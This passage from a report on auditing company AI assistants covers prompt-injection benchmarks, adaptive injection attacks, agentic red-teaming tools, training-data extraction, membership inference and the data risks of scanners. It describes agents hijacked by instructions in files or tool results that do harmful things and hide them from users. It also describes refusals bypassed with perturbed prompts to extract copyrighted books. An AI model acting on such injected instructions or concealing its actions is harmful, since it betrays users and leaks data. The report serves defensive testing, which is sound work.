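The measure of success also changes from forbidden words to wrong actions. Hofer and colleagues explain that AgentDojo runs a small program after each test to check whether, for instance, the agent sent the message or transferred the money. This check avoids most of the evaluator errors described earlier and catches attacks that leave no sign in the answer. In 32 of the 41 scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and then gave the user a reply that hid it.

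An attack can succeed while the user gets what they asked for, so checking whether the agent did its job is a poor test of whether someone hijacked it. *SecPO* (2026) describes a coding agent that repaired a software environment as requested but also wrote and ran code with weak cryptography, following instructions in a project file. In the study's tests on a large agent platform, the agent still completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks.

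Yes-or-no checks on actions can miss partial successes. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of five benchmarks relied mainly on such checks. If an injection orders the assistant to forward ten messages and it forwards one, a strict check may record the attack as a failure. Kurakin and colleagues give partial scores for calling the right tool with the wrong details, although they count only a near-exact match as a success. A scanner should report these near misses separately, since a small change of wording may turn them into full successes.

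Agents also carry state from one step to the next. A file that the agent saves in step three may contain the instruction it follows in step nine, or in another session. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested this with poisoned add-ons that leave files behind for later work, and found successful attacks through the add-ons' instructions, code and data. A test that ends with the agent's first reply can't find these attacks. The tester also has to reset the mailbox and files between runs so that one test doesn't contaminate the next. Every test has to run in an isolated environment so that wrong actions do no real harm.

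### From AgentDojo to AutoDojo

AgentDojo has 629 security test cases, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026). *PI-Hunter* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a 2026 extension that adds 60 more open-ended tasks and 560 injection cases. Both normally use prewritten attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks from both but uses a model to write new injections for each target. The model looks at which earlier injections worked, suggests why the others failed and writes another. It gets only six rounds and learns only how many times each injection succeeded.

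Ma and colleagues count the share of test cases in which the final injection works. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack never got past the PIGuard filter, while the rewritten injections succeeded in 28% of cases. Against another filter, DataFilter, rewriting raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4%. Against DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a plan based on the user's request, the rate stayed lower, rising from 2.6% to 6.4%. With no defence, the rewritten injections succeeded in 52.4% of cases, compared with 23.1% for the best earlier adaptive attack given the same number of tries at the target.

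Some models newer than GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small, are not much safer. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fixed attack worked only somewhat less often with no defence, and the rewritten attack reached 9% against DRIFT, more than on GPT-4o-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted far better. The fixed attack worked in 0.3% of cases with no defence, and the rewritten attack raised the rate against DRIFT from 0.3% to only 1.5%. Hofer and colleagues tested TAP on 80 pairs of user tasks and attacks, and report a success rate of about 5% on GPT-5 and 45% on a small open-weight model. They also report that at least one of four independent attempts succeeded on GPT-5 in about 30% of cases. Four attempts with a 5% success rate could succeed in at most 20% of cases, so the two GPT-5 figures must measure different things.

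The wording of the user's request mattered as much as some defences. Ma and colleagues distinguished precise requests, such as changing an address to one the user supplies, from open-ended ones, such as "do everything on my to-do list", where outside text determines what the agent does. Without a defence, the fixed attack worked on GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of the open-ended cases and in 43% to 64% of the more precise ones. If employees tell the company assistant to "deal with this ticket", a scan that uses only precise requests will understate the risk.

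Defenses can also make agents less useful. PIGuard and Protect AI's filter reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model. An assistant that does nothing would pass any injection test, so a scanner should report how many tasks were completed as well as how many attacks were blocked.

### Tools in which an agent composes the attacks

Setting up a scan takes skill and time because there are dozens of techniques to combine. Some vendors now offer an agent that does it. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers describe one from their company, Dreadnode, in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026). The user describes in plain language what to test, and the agent picks from more than 45 attacks and 450 transforms (ways of disguising a prompt, such as translation or role-play), runs them, and sorts the results by severity.

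The case for this approach is that specialists can spend their time deciding what to test instead of writing code, and that non-specialists can run tests too. In Dreadnode's demonstration, the agent attacked Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model from Meta, with 68 harmful goals. Without anyone writing code, it ran 674 attacks containing 7,727 trials in about three hours.

The headline attack success rate was 85%, but the tool classed only 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks, another 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. The 85% matches the 573 "findings" divided by 674. Subtracting the jailbreaks and partial successes from the findings leaves 152, which is also the number of findings rated low severity. The headline rate therefore appears to count 152 attacks that the tool classed as refusals. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote and judged the attacks.

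The demonstration provides little evidence about whether the agent chooses well. It used 3 types of attack and 5 transform settings, one of which was no transform. By the tool's own count, undisguised prompts achieved 80%, more than prompts in Base64. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agent's choices with an expert's, and that no catalogue of attacks can be complete. Their claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours is plausible for the setup, but they ran no controlled comparison.

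Independent research supports some parts of Dreadnode's agent. Hofer and colleagues built their version of TAP on Dreadnode's code, and it beat a gradient-based attack by 45% to 24% on the small model. Results depended heavily on the attacker model. More capable models wrote better injections, but some safety-trained ones refused to write them. Neither this work nor the Google DeepMind swarm tested Dreadnode's agent itself, so a buyer should run it against a known target, alongside a simple script with the same number of calls. The buyer should also ask which attacker model the agent uses, because that model's refusals can make a target look secure.

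### What fixed suites are still good for

Fixed suites remain the best way to compare two versions of a system. An adaptive attack writes different prompts each time, so a higher success rate may mean that the assistant is weaker or that the search found better prompts by chance. At the price given earlier, a fixed suite of 1,000 prompts would cost about $6 to run after each change.

If a well-known attack from a test suite works, the company has a problem that any amateur could exploit. The company learns much less if every attack on the list fails, as the zeros for GPT-5 Mini show. Most suites also use general templates that are not tailored to the specific task.

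The company can combine the two approaches by running an adaptive attack before major releases and adding every success to its own fixed list, which it then runs after each change. It should repeat each saved attack several times, because attacks that succeeded in the competition often failed when the organisers sent them to the same model again. It should keep the list private and refresh it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the competition's organisers have held new rounds through August 2026, and Dziemian and colleagues planned new scenarios for each round.

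### What a clean scan shows

A clean scan shows that certain attacks, tried a certain number of times, failed against one configuration. The previous section's limit, 3 divided by the number of tries, applies only to further attacks of the same kind. If 3,000 English prompts typed into the chat window all fail, the success rate for similar prompts is probably below 0.1%. The result gives no limit for attacks hidden in a Portuguese invoice or a tool description. Nasr and colleagues make the general point that failing to break a defence doesn't prove it is robust.

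A scanner should therefore report coverage as a grid of goals, techniques, languages and entry points, with the number of tries in each cell and the empty cells visible. For adaptive attacks it should add the attacker model and the limit on queries. What the grid has to include depends on the system:

| System | Coverage to require | Where to look for success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant without documents or tools | Each rule in the company's policy, in each language its users write, with a fixed list and adaptive attacks over several turns | The full answers |
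| Assistant with retrieval | The same, plus injected text in every source that outsiders can write to | The answers, including links and images that load by themselves |
| Agent with tools | The same, plus tool results and outside suppliers' tool descriptions, with both precise and open-ended requests | Mail, files and accounts after each run, and whether the agent completed the user's task |
| Agent with memory, or several agents | The same, plus saved files and messages between agents, over several sessions | The actions of every agent, including in later sessions |

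## How leakage of sensitive training and working data is measured

When a scanner reports that an attack obtained confidential data, the company still has to find out where the data came from, because the fix depends on the source. If the company's assistant tells a junior employee what a colleague earns, the figure may come from a retrieved salary file or from a help-desk ticket that the model memorised during fine-tuning. The model may also have invented a plausible number, in which case nothing leaked.

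### Five places where sensitive data can sit

Pretraining and fine-tuning text leave traces in the model's weights. Retrieved documents, conversation history and the system prompt are working data, which the model receives only as input.

| Place | What leaks | Test that finds it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | A passage the developer trained on, such as a book or a web page with someone's address | Give the model the start of a known passage and compare its continuation with the original | Black box, though token probabilities (grey box) make the test far more sensitive |
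| Fine-tuning text | Names, complaints and phone numbers from help-desk tickets | Canaries, the openings of real tickets, and membership inference | Grey box, plus control of the training data for canaries |
| Retrieved documents | A passage that this employee has no right to read | Search the index under different employees' logins | Grey box, with test accounts |
| Conversation history | One employee's messages, shown to another | Type a made-up phrase in one account and try to obtain it from a second | Black box, with two accounts |
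| System prompt | The company's instructions and any secrets in them | Ask for the prompt in many ways and compare the answers with the real text | Black box for the attack, grey box to check the result |

Working data is easier to test because the tester can plant a known string and search for it in the model's output. Comparing the output with the real text matters most for the system prompt, since a model may produce a convincing imitation of its instructions without revealing them.

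### A missing permission check that looks like a model leak

Suppose the salary answer was correct. The search component used its own account, which can read the whole shared drive, and put the salary file into the model's input. The model then answered from that file. This is an ordinary access fault, like a web shop that shows another customer's invoice to anyone who changes the number in the address bar. A prompt scanner would still record it as a disclosure of personal data by the model.

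Three checks can show whether a model copied a leaked salary from a retrieved file or memorised it in training. The tester can look in the log for the passages that were retrieved, ask the question again with retrieval switched off, or change the salary in a test copy of the file. If the answer changes to match the new salary, the model is copying from its input. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of fine-tuning, uses the same substitution to tell copying from recall.

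The right fix is a permission filter in the search component, so that the passage never reaches the model. OWASP's test of the index under different employees' credentials is enough to check the fix, so the company doesn't need to measure an attack success rate.

A permission filter can't protect a memorised ticket, because every employee queries the same weights. That leak needs different measurements.

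### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised training text if its weights store the text in a way that lets someone get the model to reproduce it. Extraction is getting the model to do so. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, in which the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and checks whether it produces the other 50 word for word.

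In membership inference, the tester has a complete record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. The tester looks for a difference in the model's behaviour, typically that it assigns the record a higher probability than similar text it was not trained on. The result is a score, and the model does not have to output any text.

A successful extraction proves that the model memorised the text, and therefore that the text was in the training data. But a model may have trained on text and kept nothing that anyone can recover, or kept only a statistical trace that a membership test detects but no prompt can turn back into words. Some researchers count this trace as memorisation too, so a buyer should ask which meaning a vendor's report uses.

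The two attacks also expose different information. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026), from the French data protection authority, gives the example of a register of psychiatric patients, where being listed is itself sensitive. For the company assistant, the contents of help desk tickets are the greater concern, because membership reveals fairly little if nearly everyone on the staff has sent one.

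### Canaries and exposure

The company can't easily tell which of its thousands of help-desk tickets the model memorised, but it can add a few fake tickets containing made-up secrets, called canaries, to the training data and measure how much the model leaks them. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) set out this method and applied it to Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in e-mails.

1. The tester writes a sentence with a gap, such as "Noel Adler's staff number is", and fills the gap with a random nine-digit number.
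2. The tester adds the sentence to the fine-tuning data a chosen number of times.
3. The company fine-tunes the model as usual.
4. The tester has the model calculate how probable each possible number is in that gap, and ranks the numbers from most to least probable.
5. The tester converts the true number's rank into a score called exposure.

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of candidates})-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

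There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so the exposure of the true number is $\log_2(10^9)$, or about 29.9 bits, minus $\log_2$ of its rank among them. If it ranks first, the exposure is about 30 bits, the highest possible. At rank 1,000 it is about 20 bits. Each halving of the rank adds one bit.

Because the tester chose the canary's number at random, a model not trained on it is equally likely to rank it anywhere in the list. The probability of an exposure of at least $e$ bits by luck is therefore about $2^{-e}$. Luck would give about one in 1,000 canaries a score of ten bits or more, so a single canary with that score is good evidence of memorisation. A score of two bits is weak evidence, since a quarter of canaries would reach it by luck.

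Scoring all billion candidates at 1,000 a second would take about 12 days, so a tester may prefer to score a random million. If the true number scores better than all of them, its rank is very probably within about the top 3,000, which puts the exposure at 18 bits or more. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid sampling by using four-digit codes and scoring all 10,000, which limits exposure to 13.3 bits.

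Exposure measures rank, and a secret that ranks first won't necessarily appear in an answer. Suppose the true code is 7294, and the model gives the first digit a 51% chance of being 3 and a 49% chance of being 7. After a 7, it gives 294 a 100% chance, but after a 3, it gives all 1,000 possible endings equal chances. The true code then has a 49% chance, and each code that starts with 3 has about 0.05%. The secret ranks first, yet at temperature 0 the software always picks 3 as the first digit, so it never prints the secret. A canary report should therefore give the exposure and the recovery rate separately.

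### From one attempt to many

The standard extraction test, run at temperature 0, can miss real text that a model has memorized. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a 50-token passage for which the model ranked one correct token second. Because the test always picks the top-ranked token, it recorded no extraction. With ordinary random sampling, the model reproduced the whole passage in 16.2% of attempts.

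Their alternative is to calculate the chance $p_z$ that one random sample reproduces the record exactly. The tester feeds in the true text, reads off the probability of each token and multiplies them. Even 50 tokens with an 87% chance each have only about a 0.1% chance of all appearing together. The K-try formula, rearranged, then gives the number of samples $n$ at which the record will have appeared at least once with probability $p$:

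$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

If a record has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each sample, a tester needs about 693 samples for a 50% chance of seeing it at least once, and about 2,300 for a 90% chance. The tester can calculate these figures from a single pass through the model instead of making thousands of attempts. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues checked this method on 250 passages by generating 1,000 samples for each, and the predicted and observed rates matched.

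They deliberately set no cutoff for what counts as extractable, because that depends on the data and the attacker. An employee who can ask 200 questions a day would reach 693 questions in four days. The attacker also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy with a phone number, because one can call it, and harder with the text of a complaint. Rate limits help by slowing the attack, though several employees can pool their attempts.

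The calculation needs token probabilities for text that the tester supplies. A company that runs an open-weight model can get these probabilities, but many customers of hosted models can't and have to sample the model's outputs instead.

### Books from open-weight and commercial models

Early extraction experiments recovered short passages of training text, but recent ones have recovered whole books. In one early attack, described by Ahmed and colleagues, researchers in 2023 asked ChatGPT 3.5 to repeat a word forever, and it eventually began to output training text. The longest string they recovered was slightly over 4,000 characters.

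In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, after supplying only a short opening. They used beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once and so avoids the wrong turn described above. Beam search requires control over how the software picks tokens, which customers of a hosted model usually lack.

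Ahmed and colleagues then tried four commercial models in August and September 2025, with black-box access only. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book and an instruction to continue it word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered copies of the instruction, with swapped letters and shuffled words, until one worked. After that they simply kept asking for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in order. For the first Harry Potter novel, the results were:

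| Model | Altered instructions needed | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

These results come from single runs, with settings the researchers tuned separately for each model, so they can't be used to rank the models by safety. Even GPT-4.1's 4% comes to about 3,200 words. The team mostly chose books that Llama was already known to have memorised heavily, and most of its experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

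As a control, which every extraction test should copy, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training. None of the models could continue it, so it is unlikely that the method counts good guesses as memorized text. The strict matching rule also reduces that risk. When tested on *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote pages with the right characters and roughly the right events, but none of them counted because the wording differed from the book's.

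The experiment shows that refusals and output filters can hide memorised text without removing it. It is much weaker evidence of how likely a given help-desk ticket from a company is to leak, because a famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, in whole or in part, while most tickets appear once.

### Leakage after fine-tuning

Schwarzschild and colleagues come closer to the company's situation. They fine-tuned models to rewrite rough e-mails in formal language, and attached a four-digit code to some of the made-up senders. The codes stand in for personal data such as staff numbers, so the experiment can test for that kind of leakage without using any real person's details.

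Each training example had an input (the rough e-mail) and a target (the formal version), and the researchers trained the model to predict only the target. The code always appeared in the target, and the researchers varied whether it also appeared in the input.

How well the model recalled the code depended heavily on whether the training input contained it. When it did, the model learned to copy the code and could hardly recall it after training without seeing it, even after many repetitions. When the input left the code out, the model could predict it only by memorizing it, and a few repetitions could be enough for reliable recall.

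The company's tickets would have the same difference. If an employee writes a staff number in the question and the technician repeats it in the reply, the model can copy it from the question. But if the technician adds a colleague's mobile number that isn't in the question, the model has to memorise it to reproduce it correctly. A canary test that plants only numbers repeated from the question could reassure the company while missing the numbers most at risk.

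A canary's measured exposure also depended on the other canaries in the data. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on a mixture of canaries that appeared between 2 and 64 times each. Those that appeared only twice had an exposure well above chance, and many that appeared four times came out word for word at temperature 0. When every canary appeared just twice, exposure fell to the level of chance. The mixed data also contained more canary appearances in total, so the two runs differed in more than the mix of repetition counts. Even so, a finding that two repetitions are safe in one audit can be false in another audit of the same model.

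Canaries that appeared late in training could show more memorisation than those that appeared earlier but more often. A tester should spread canaries through the training run and vary how often they appear, to match the real data as closely as possible. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, with it hidden, and with it replaced by another.

### Are membership tests on language models valid?

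Many published membership tests had good reported results on large models, with an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Critics found a flaw in how researchers built many of these tests. Researchers didn't know what was in a commercial model's training data, so they treated older texts as members and texts from after the training cutoff as non-members. Newer articles mention newer events, so a test can separate the two groups by age without measuring anything about the model. In fairer comparisons, with members and non-members from the same source, the attacks often did barely better than guessing.

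That left open whether membership inference can't work on language models or whether these attacks were merely weak. The strongest known attacks require training many reference models, which is far too expensive at the size of a commercial model. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran such attacks at the largest scale they could manage, training more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text.

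Their attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), works on one record at a time. Some of the reference models trained on the record and some didn't. The attacker measures how surprising each model finds it, which gives one spread of values for "in" and another for "out", and then measures the target model. The score is

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{target's value}\mid \text{record in the training data})}{\Pr(\text{target's value}\mid \text{record not in it})}$$

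A score above 1 suggests that an example was in the training data. With 128 reference models, the attack did better than guessing, but its highest AUC under normal training conditions was 0.699, on a model with 85 million parameters. On the largest model, its AUC was only 0.553.

The critics were right about the evidence, but there is a real signal, as the defenders claimed. It is too weak to reveal much about a single record. Among the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Half of all the candidates were in the training data, so guessing would have found about 500. If only one candidate in 100 had been, about 2% of such flags would have been correct with evidence of the same strength. The result for many records could also change with the random order of the training data.

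None of the 713 items could be extracted in practice. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one. A vendor that reports a good membership score has therefore not shown that anyone can extract the data.

Membership tests make more sense for fine-tuning. Developers often train on a small fine-tuning set several times, which strengthens the signal. In one experiment by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. That experiment involved pretraining a small model, so the figures won't carry over directly. The company also knows exactly which tickets it used, and can hold back a few hundred at random before training to serve as proper non-members from the same months and the same technicians. With 300 tickets in each group, an attack with no power would usually have an AUC between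 0.45 and 0.55, and anything clearly higher would be a real signal.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed extraction, like any other clean scan, does not prove that there is nothing to find. For example, GPT-4.1 stopped reproducing a book at the end of the first chapter, and a tester who gave up there might have concluded that it had memorised nothing more. Ahmed and colleagues found that the model sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier, and that starting again from the first sentence of later chapters could extract more of a book.

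An attack can also fail because the tester gave the wrong opening words, the model ran at temperature 0, or a filter blocked the answer. A different attacker may avoid all three problems. With open weights, there is no outer filter to rely on, and anyone who obtains the company's fine-tuned weights can run the model without the serving software.

Token probabilities support a stronger but still limited conclusion. If a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of generating a ticket's closing lines from its opening lines, an attacker who uses that opening and the same sampling settings is very unlikely to get them, but another opening may change the probability. A record that a membership test fails to detect may still have been in the training data, since even LiRA missed many members.

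This kind of testing cannot prove that a model contains no personal data. If the company deletes a field from the tickets before fine-tuning, it can prove that its own training did not expose the model to that field. Removing duplicate tickets also helps, because repetition makes memorisation more likely.

### Replay probes and privacy auditors

garak has a family of probes for replayed training text. Some give the model a passage with a name masked out and ask for the name. Others give the beginning of a passage and check the continuation by matching strings. The passages come from the New York Times, the Guardian, Harry Potter and other literature. By default garak runs shortened versions of these probes, and the user has to switch on the full sets.

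The texts in garak's replay probes are all public and include none of the company's tickets, so the probes test what the model's developer trained on. If the company fine-tunes a model on 20,000 complaints and then runs these probes, it will learn almost nothing about whether the model leaks those complaints.

The masked-name probes are also weak evidence of memorised passages, because a model can know a character's name from reviews and plot summaries or work it out from the rest of the sentence. AVID (2026), a public database of flaws in AI systems, records a run on Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 in which only 76 of 256 attempts passed. In the other 180, garak found the missing name in the answer. Guessing how a passage continues is harder. In AVID's record of garak's literature-completion probe on another model, rnj-1-instruct, 253 of 256 attempts passed. Because the two runs used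 different models, they don't show how much of the difference in pass rates comes from the probes.

A privacy auditor starts from the company's own records. It compares the model's behaviour on records that were in the training data with its behaviour on records that weren't, and reports how well an attacker could tell them apart. Several are available as open source or published research:

- PrivacyGuard, on Meta's research page on GitHub, offers quick membership attacks as well as LiRA and a similar attack that needs reference models, as Melis (2025) explains.
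- Privacy Meter is a library for membership inference that can support data protection impact assessments, according to its entry on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.
- PANORAMIA, by Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues (2024), in *PANORAMIA*, generates artificial records to serve as non-members. It needs only part of the training data and no retraining, which suits a company that has already fine-tuned its model and held nothing back.

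If the artificial tickets used with PANORAMIA read differently from real ones, a test may detect the difference in style rather than whether a ticket was in the training data. The company should therefore check how well a classifier can separate the two groups without using the language model.

CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month French project to build a wholly or partly open-source software library for auditing models. CNIL's partners are the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital expertise centre PEReN and a publicly funded research project. They aim to turn attacks that mostly exist as research code into tests that a company can run at reasonable cost. The call for testers lists membership inference, attribute inference (filling in a missing detail about a known person, such as their income) and the reconstruction of training data. CNIL also asks whether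 participants can supply internal values and reference models, so some of the tests will probably need far more access than a chat window provides.

The library was due for publication in autumn 2026, according to the timetable in that call. Before planning an audit around PANAME, a company should confirm that the library has been released and that it covers generative language models, not only classifiers.

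The company has to choose an auditor for its assistant before the next fine-tuning run. Canaries and held-back tickets are easy to prepare beforehand, but adding canaries after training requires training again. An auditor that needs 128 reference models would multiply the cost of the run by more than 100, so a small company will probably have to settle for canaries, a weaker membership test and direct calculation of $p_z$ on its most sensitive tickets.

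## What a testing tool does with the data it sees

When a scanner gets the company assistant to reveal a salary, the scanner has a copy of that salary and the exact prompt that obtained it. If the scanner sends them to an outside service, the test itself leaks the data.

### One test run, from configuration to log

Suppose the company wants to know whether an employee can find out what a colleague is paid. The tester fills in a configuration with the assistant's web address, a login token for a test account and a description of what the assistant does. A model reads the description and writes attacks. The scanner sends each attack to the assistant, which searches the shared drive and may copy passages from it into the answer. An evaluator reads the attack, the answer and the success criterion. The scanner then saves the results and may send its maker a short record that someone ran it.

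| What the tool handles | Where it may go | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and description of the assistant | The model that writes attacks | Learn which data the assistant can reach and which rules protect it |
| Login tokens and keys | Configuration files, or a vendor's cloud if the tester types them into a form there | Use the assistant, or run up charges on the company's account |
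| Retrieved records | The evaluator and the logs, whenever an answer quotes them | Read personal data |
| The assistant's answers | The evaluator, and the attacker model in an adaptive attack | Read whatever the attacks obtained |
| Working attacks | Local logs, a vulnerability tracker or a vendor's dashboard | Repeat the attacks |

The evaluator needs the most care because it receives every answer, including those to successful attacks. Any confidential text the assistant leaks therefore goes to the company that hosts the evaluator. The record of successful attacks also stays sensitive for longer than one for conventional software, because retraining or a new filter rarely stops every variant of an attack.

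### What leaves the company by default

Promptfoo gives the most detailed account of its data flows, in *Data Handling and Privacy*. The tool always calls the target from the user's machine. It can write the attacks and grade the answers either locally or on Promptfoo's servers, and it uses the servers by default if the user has neither an OpenAI key nor a working ChatGPT login on their machine.

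In that default mode, Promptfoo's servers receive the description of the application, the test settings and the user's e-mail address. For grading, they also receive each attack, the target's answer and the grading criteria. They do not receive model weights, keys stored in the machine's environment variables, or files that the user has not put into a prompt. But they do receive any login details that the user types into the forms for setting up a target. The command that prepares poisoned documents for retrieval tests always sends the complete documents, even when the company has its own key.

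The description alone can reveal a lot. In Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, the sample description of a healthcare assistant lists the records the assistant can reach, its security measures, the format of its patient numbers and the names of two doctors. Such details help a model write relevant attacks, but a company can keep the formats and invent the names.

A company that supplies an OpenAI key sends the same material through its own OpenAI account instead. Its own contract with OpenAI then covers the data, but the answers still go outside the company.

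Promptfoo is less clear elsewhere. On its GitHub page, it promises that evaluations run entirely locally and that prompts never leave the user's machine. In a description of the data it collects, it presents sending red-team prompts to its servers as opt-in. The data-handling page is the most specific of the three, so it is the best one for a buyer to rely on.

Promptfoo users can switch off remote generation with one setting, but usage reports, licence checks and the sharing of results have separate controls. Usage reports include the commands and types of test that someone ran, and sometimes an e-mail address, but no prompts or answers. Opting out of them sends one last record, as Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions* explains. Promptfoo also warns there that its offline settings are not a firewall. For strict isolation, it recommends blocking outgoing traffic at the network or buying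 its on-premises edition.

With garak, the main exposure is on the tester's own disk, where the report log described in garak's *our features* keeps every prompt and response. Garak's rule-based evaluators need no outside model. Its debug log continues across runs, so someone who deletes a scan's report should check that log as well. A company can also upload garak's list of successful attacks to DefectDojo, a program for tracking security findings, where anyone with access may be able to read it.

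PyRIT's users choose the attacker, target and evaluator in their own scripts, so those scripts determine where the data goes. A script copied from an example may well send data to a hosted model. For all three tools, the most reliable check is to run the tool once against a dummy assistant and record every outside address the machine contacts.

### The cost of keeping everything local

Promptfoo describes the quality of locally generated attacks as "generally low for most models". It gives no measurements to support this, and it runs the hosted service it recommends instead. The claim is consistent with the tests by Hofer and colleagues described earlier, in which weaker attacker models wrote worse injections.

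The loss from using a self-hosted model looks smaller for evaluation. In the Fujitsu study, Phi-4, which a company can run on its own machines, scored 7 points below the best hosted evaluator.

Some of Promptfoo's tests require remote generation, including those for indirect prompt injection and for unauthorised access to other users' data or to functions reserved for more privileged users. Two of its three default attack strategies also require it. A company that disables remote generation and changes nothing else would therefore lose the poisoned-invoice attack, probably the most important one for its assistant. The on-premises edition runs every test on the company's own hardware. Without that edition, the company has to write those injections itself or take them from a benchmark such as AgentDojo.

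Isolation can also disable tests in less obvious ways. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* notes that on a cluster without internet access, the attack that translates prompts into other languages can't download the models it needs. The tester should compare the list of planned attacks with the log, because a summary may make an attack that never ran look like one that ran and failed.

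A company can avoid part of this trade-off by splitting the run. Promptfoo's usual command generates the attacks and then runs them, but each step also has its own command. The company can use the hosted service to generate attacks from a description with invented details, review the resulting file, and move it to an isolated environment. There it can run the attacks on the real assistant and grade the answers with a local model, so the answers never reach the hosted service. This doesn't work for adaptive attacks, which depend on the answers.

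### Made-up, masked and real records

The choice of test data decides how much harm a leak from the test could do. It also limits what the test can find.

Synthetic records are the safest option. The company fills a copy of the assistant's index with invented employees, salaries and complaints, and can then send the answers to any evaluator without exposing anyone. Because the company knows what it planted, a plain text search can find most leaks. But invented data is usually tidier than real data. It is unlikely to include anything like the salary spreadsheet that a manager saved in a public folder in 2021, or the scanned contract that the search component misreads. Testing with invented data also can't establish whether the fine-tuned model memorised real tickets.

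Masked records are real records with the identifying details replaced, so they keep the abbreviations, pasted e-mail chains and odd formats. Masking free text is imperfect. If 20,000 tickets contain three names each and the software catches 99% of them, 600 names remain. Colleagues may also recognise the author of a complaint from her job and office. Masking can distort the test too. A phone-number filter won't detect a row of Xs, so an attack may seem to evade a filter that would have stopped it on real data. Replacing each detail with a realistic fake of the same kind avoids that problem.

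Testing with production data is the only way to check the permissions, index and documents that employees actually use. It is also the only way to measure how much the model has memorised from the real tickets, rather than from planted canaries. But every successful attack then puts real personal data into the scanner's logs.

The company can sensibly run most attacks on its assistant against a test copy that has synthetic records but the same folder structure and permission rules as the original. It can reserve production data for the few tests that need it, such as checking whether real permissions hold and which tickets the model memorised. Those tests should run on the company's own machines with a rule-based evaluator, and the report can record the ticket's number and whether the text matched instead of the text itself.

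### The scanner as a way in for attackers

A scanner is ordinary software that runs with valuable keys. Promptfoo's *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* states that the open-source tool has the same permissions as the user who starts it, and runs any code in its configuration without a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can touch). A tester who downloads someone else's configuration file should therefore treat it as a program. Agent Security Index reports that the web platform of A.I.G, a tool from the Chinese company Tencent, has no authentication, so anyone who can reach the page can use it, and that the project tells users not to put it on the public internet.

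The libraries a scanner depends on are a further risk. For example, garak can reach a target through LiteLLM, a library that lets a program call many companies' models in the same way, though an installation of garak may not include it. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on 24 March 2026 to PyPI, the public index from which Python programs normally install their libraries. The malicious code searched the machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's own.

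PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms the theft of credentials and traces the attack to an access token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran in their build process.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack only at 11:48, after a mistake in the malware crashed their system. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 that day to check for the malicious versions, and this wider window is safer to use. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads of a compromised version. Automated builds can download the same package many times,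 so this figure is not a count of victims.

A dependency scanner can now recognise the two malicious versions from OSV's formal advisory, *PYSEC-2026-2*, but on the morning of the attack it had nothing to match them against. LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs) pinned its dependencies to exact versions, so it never fetched the malicious ones. Users were exposed if they, or other software they used, requested the latest version.

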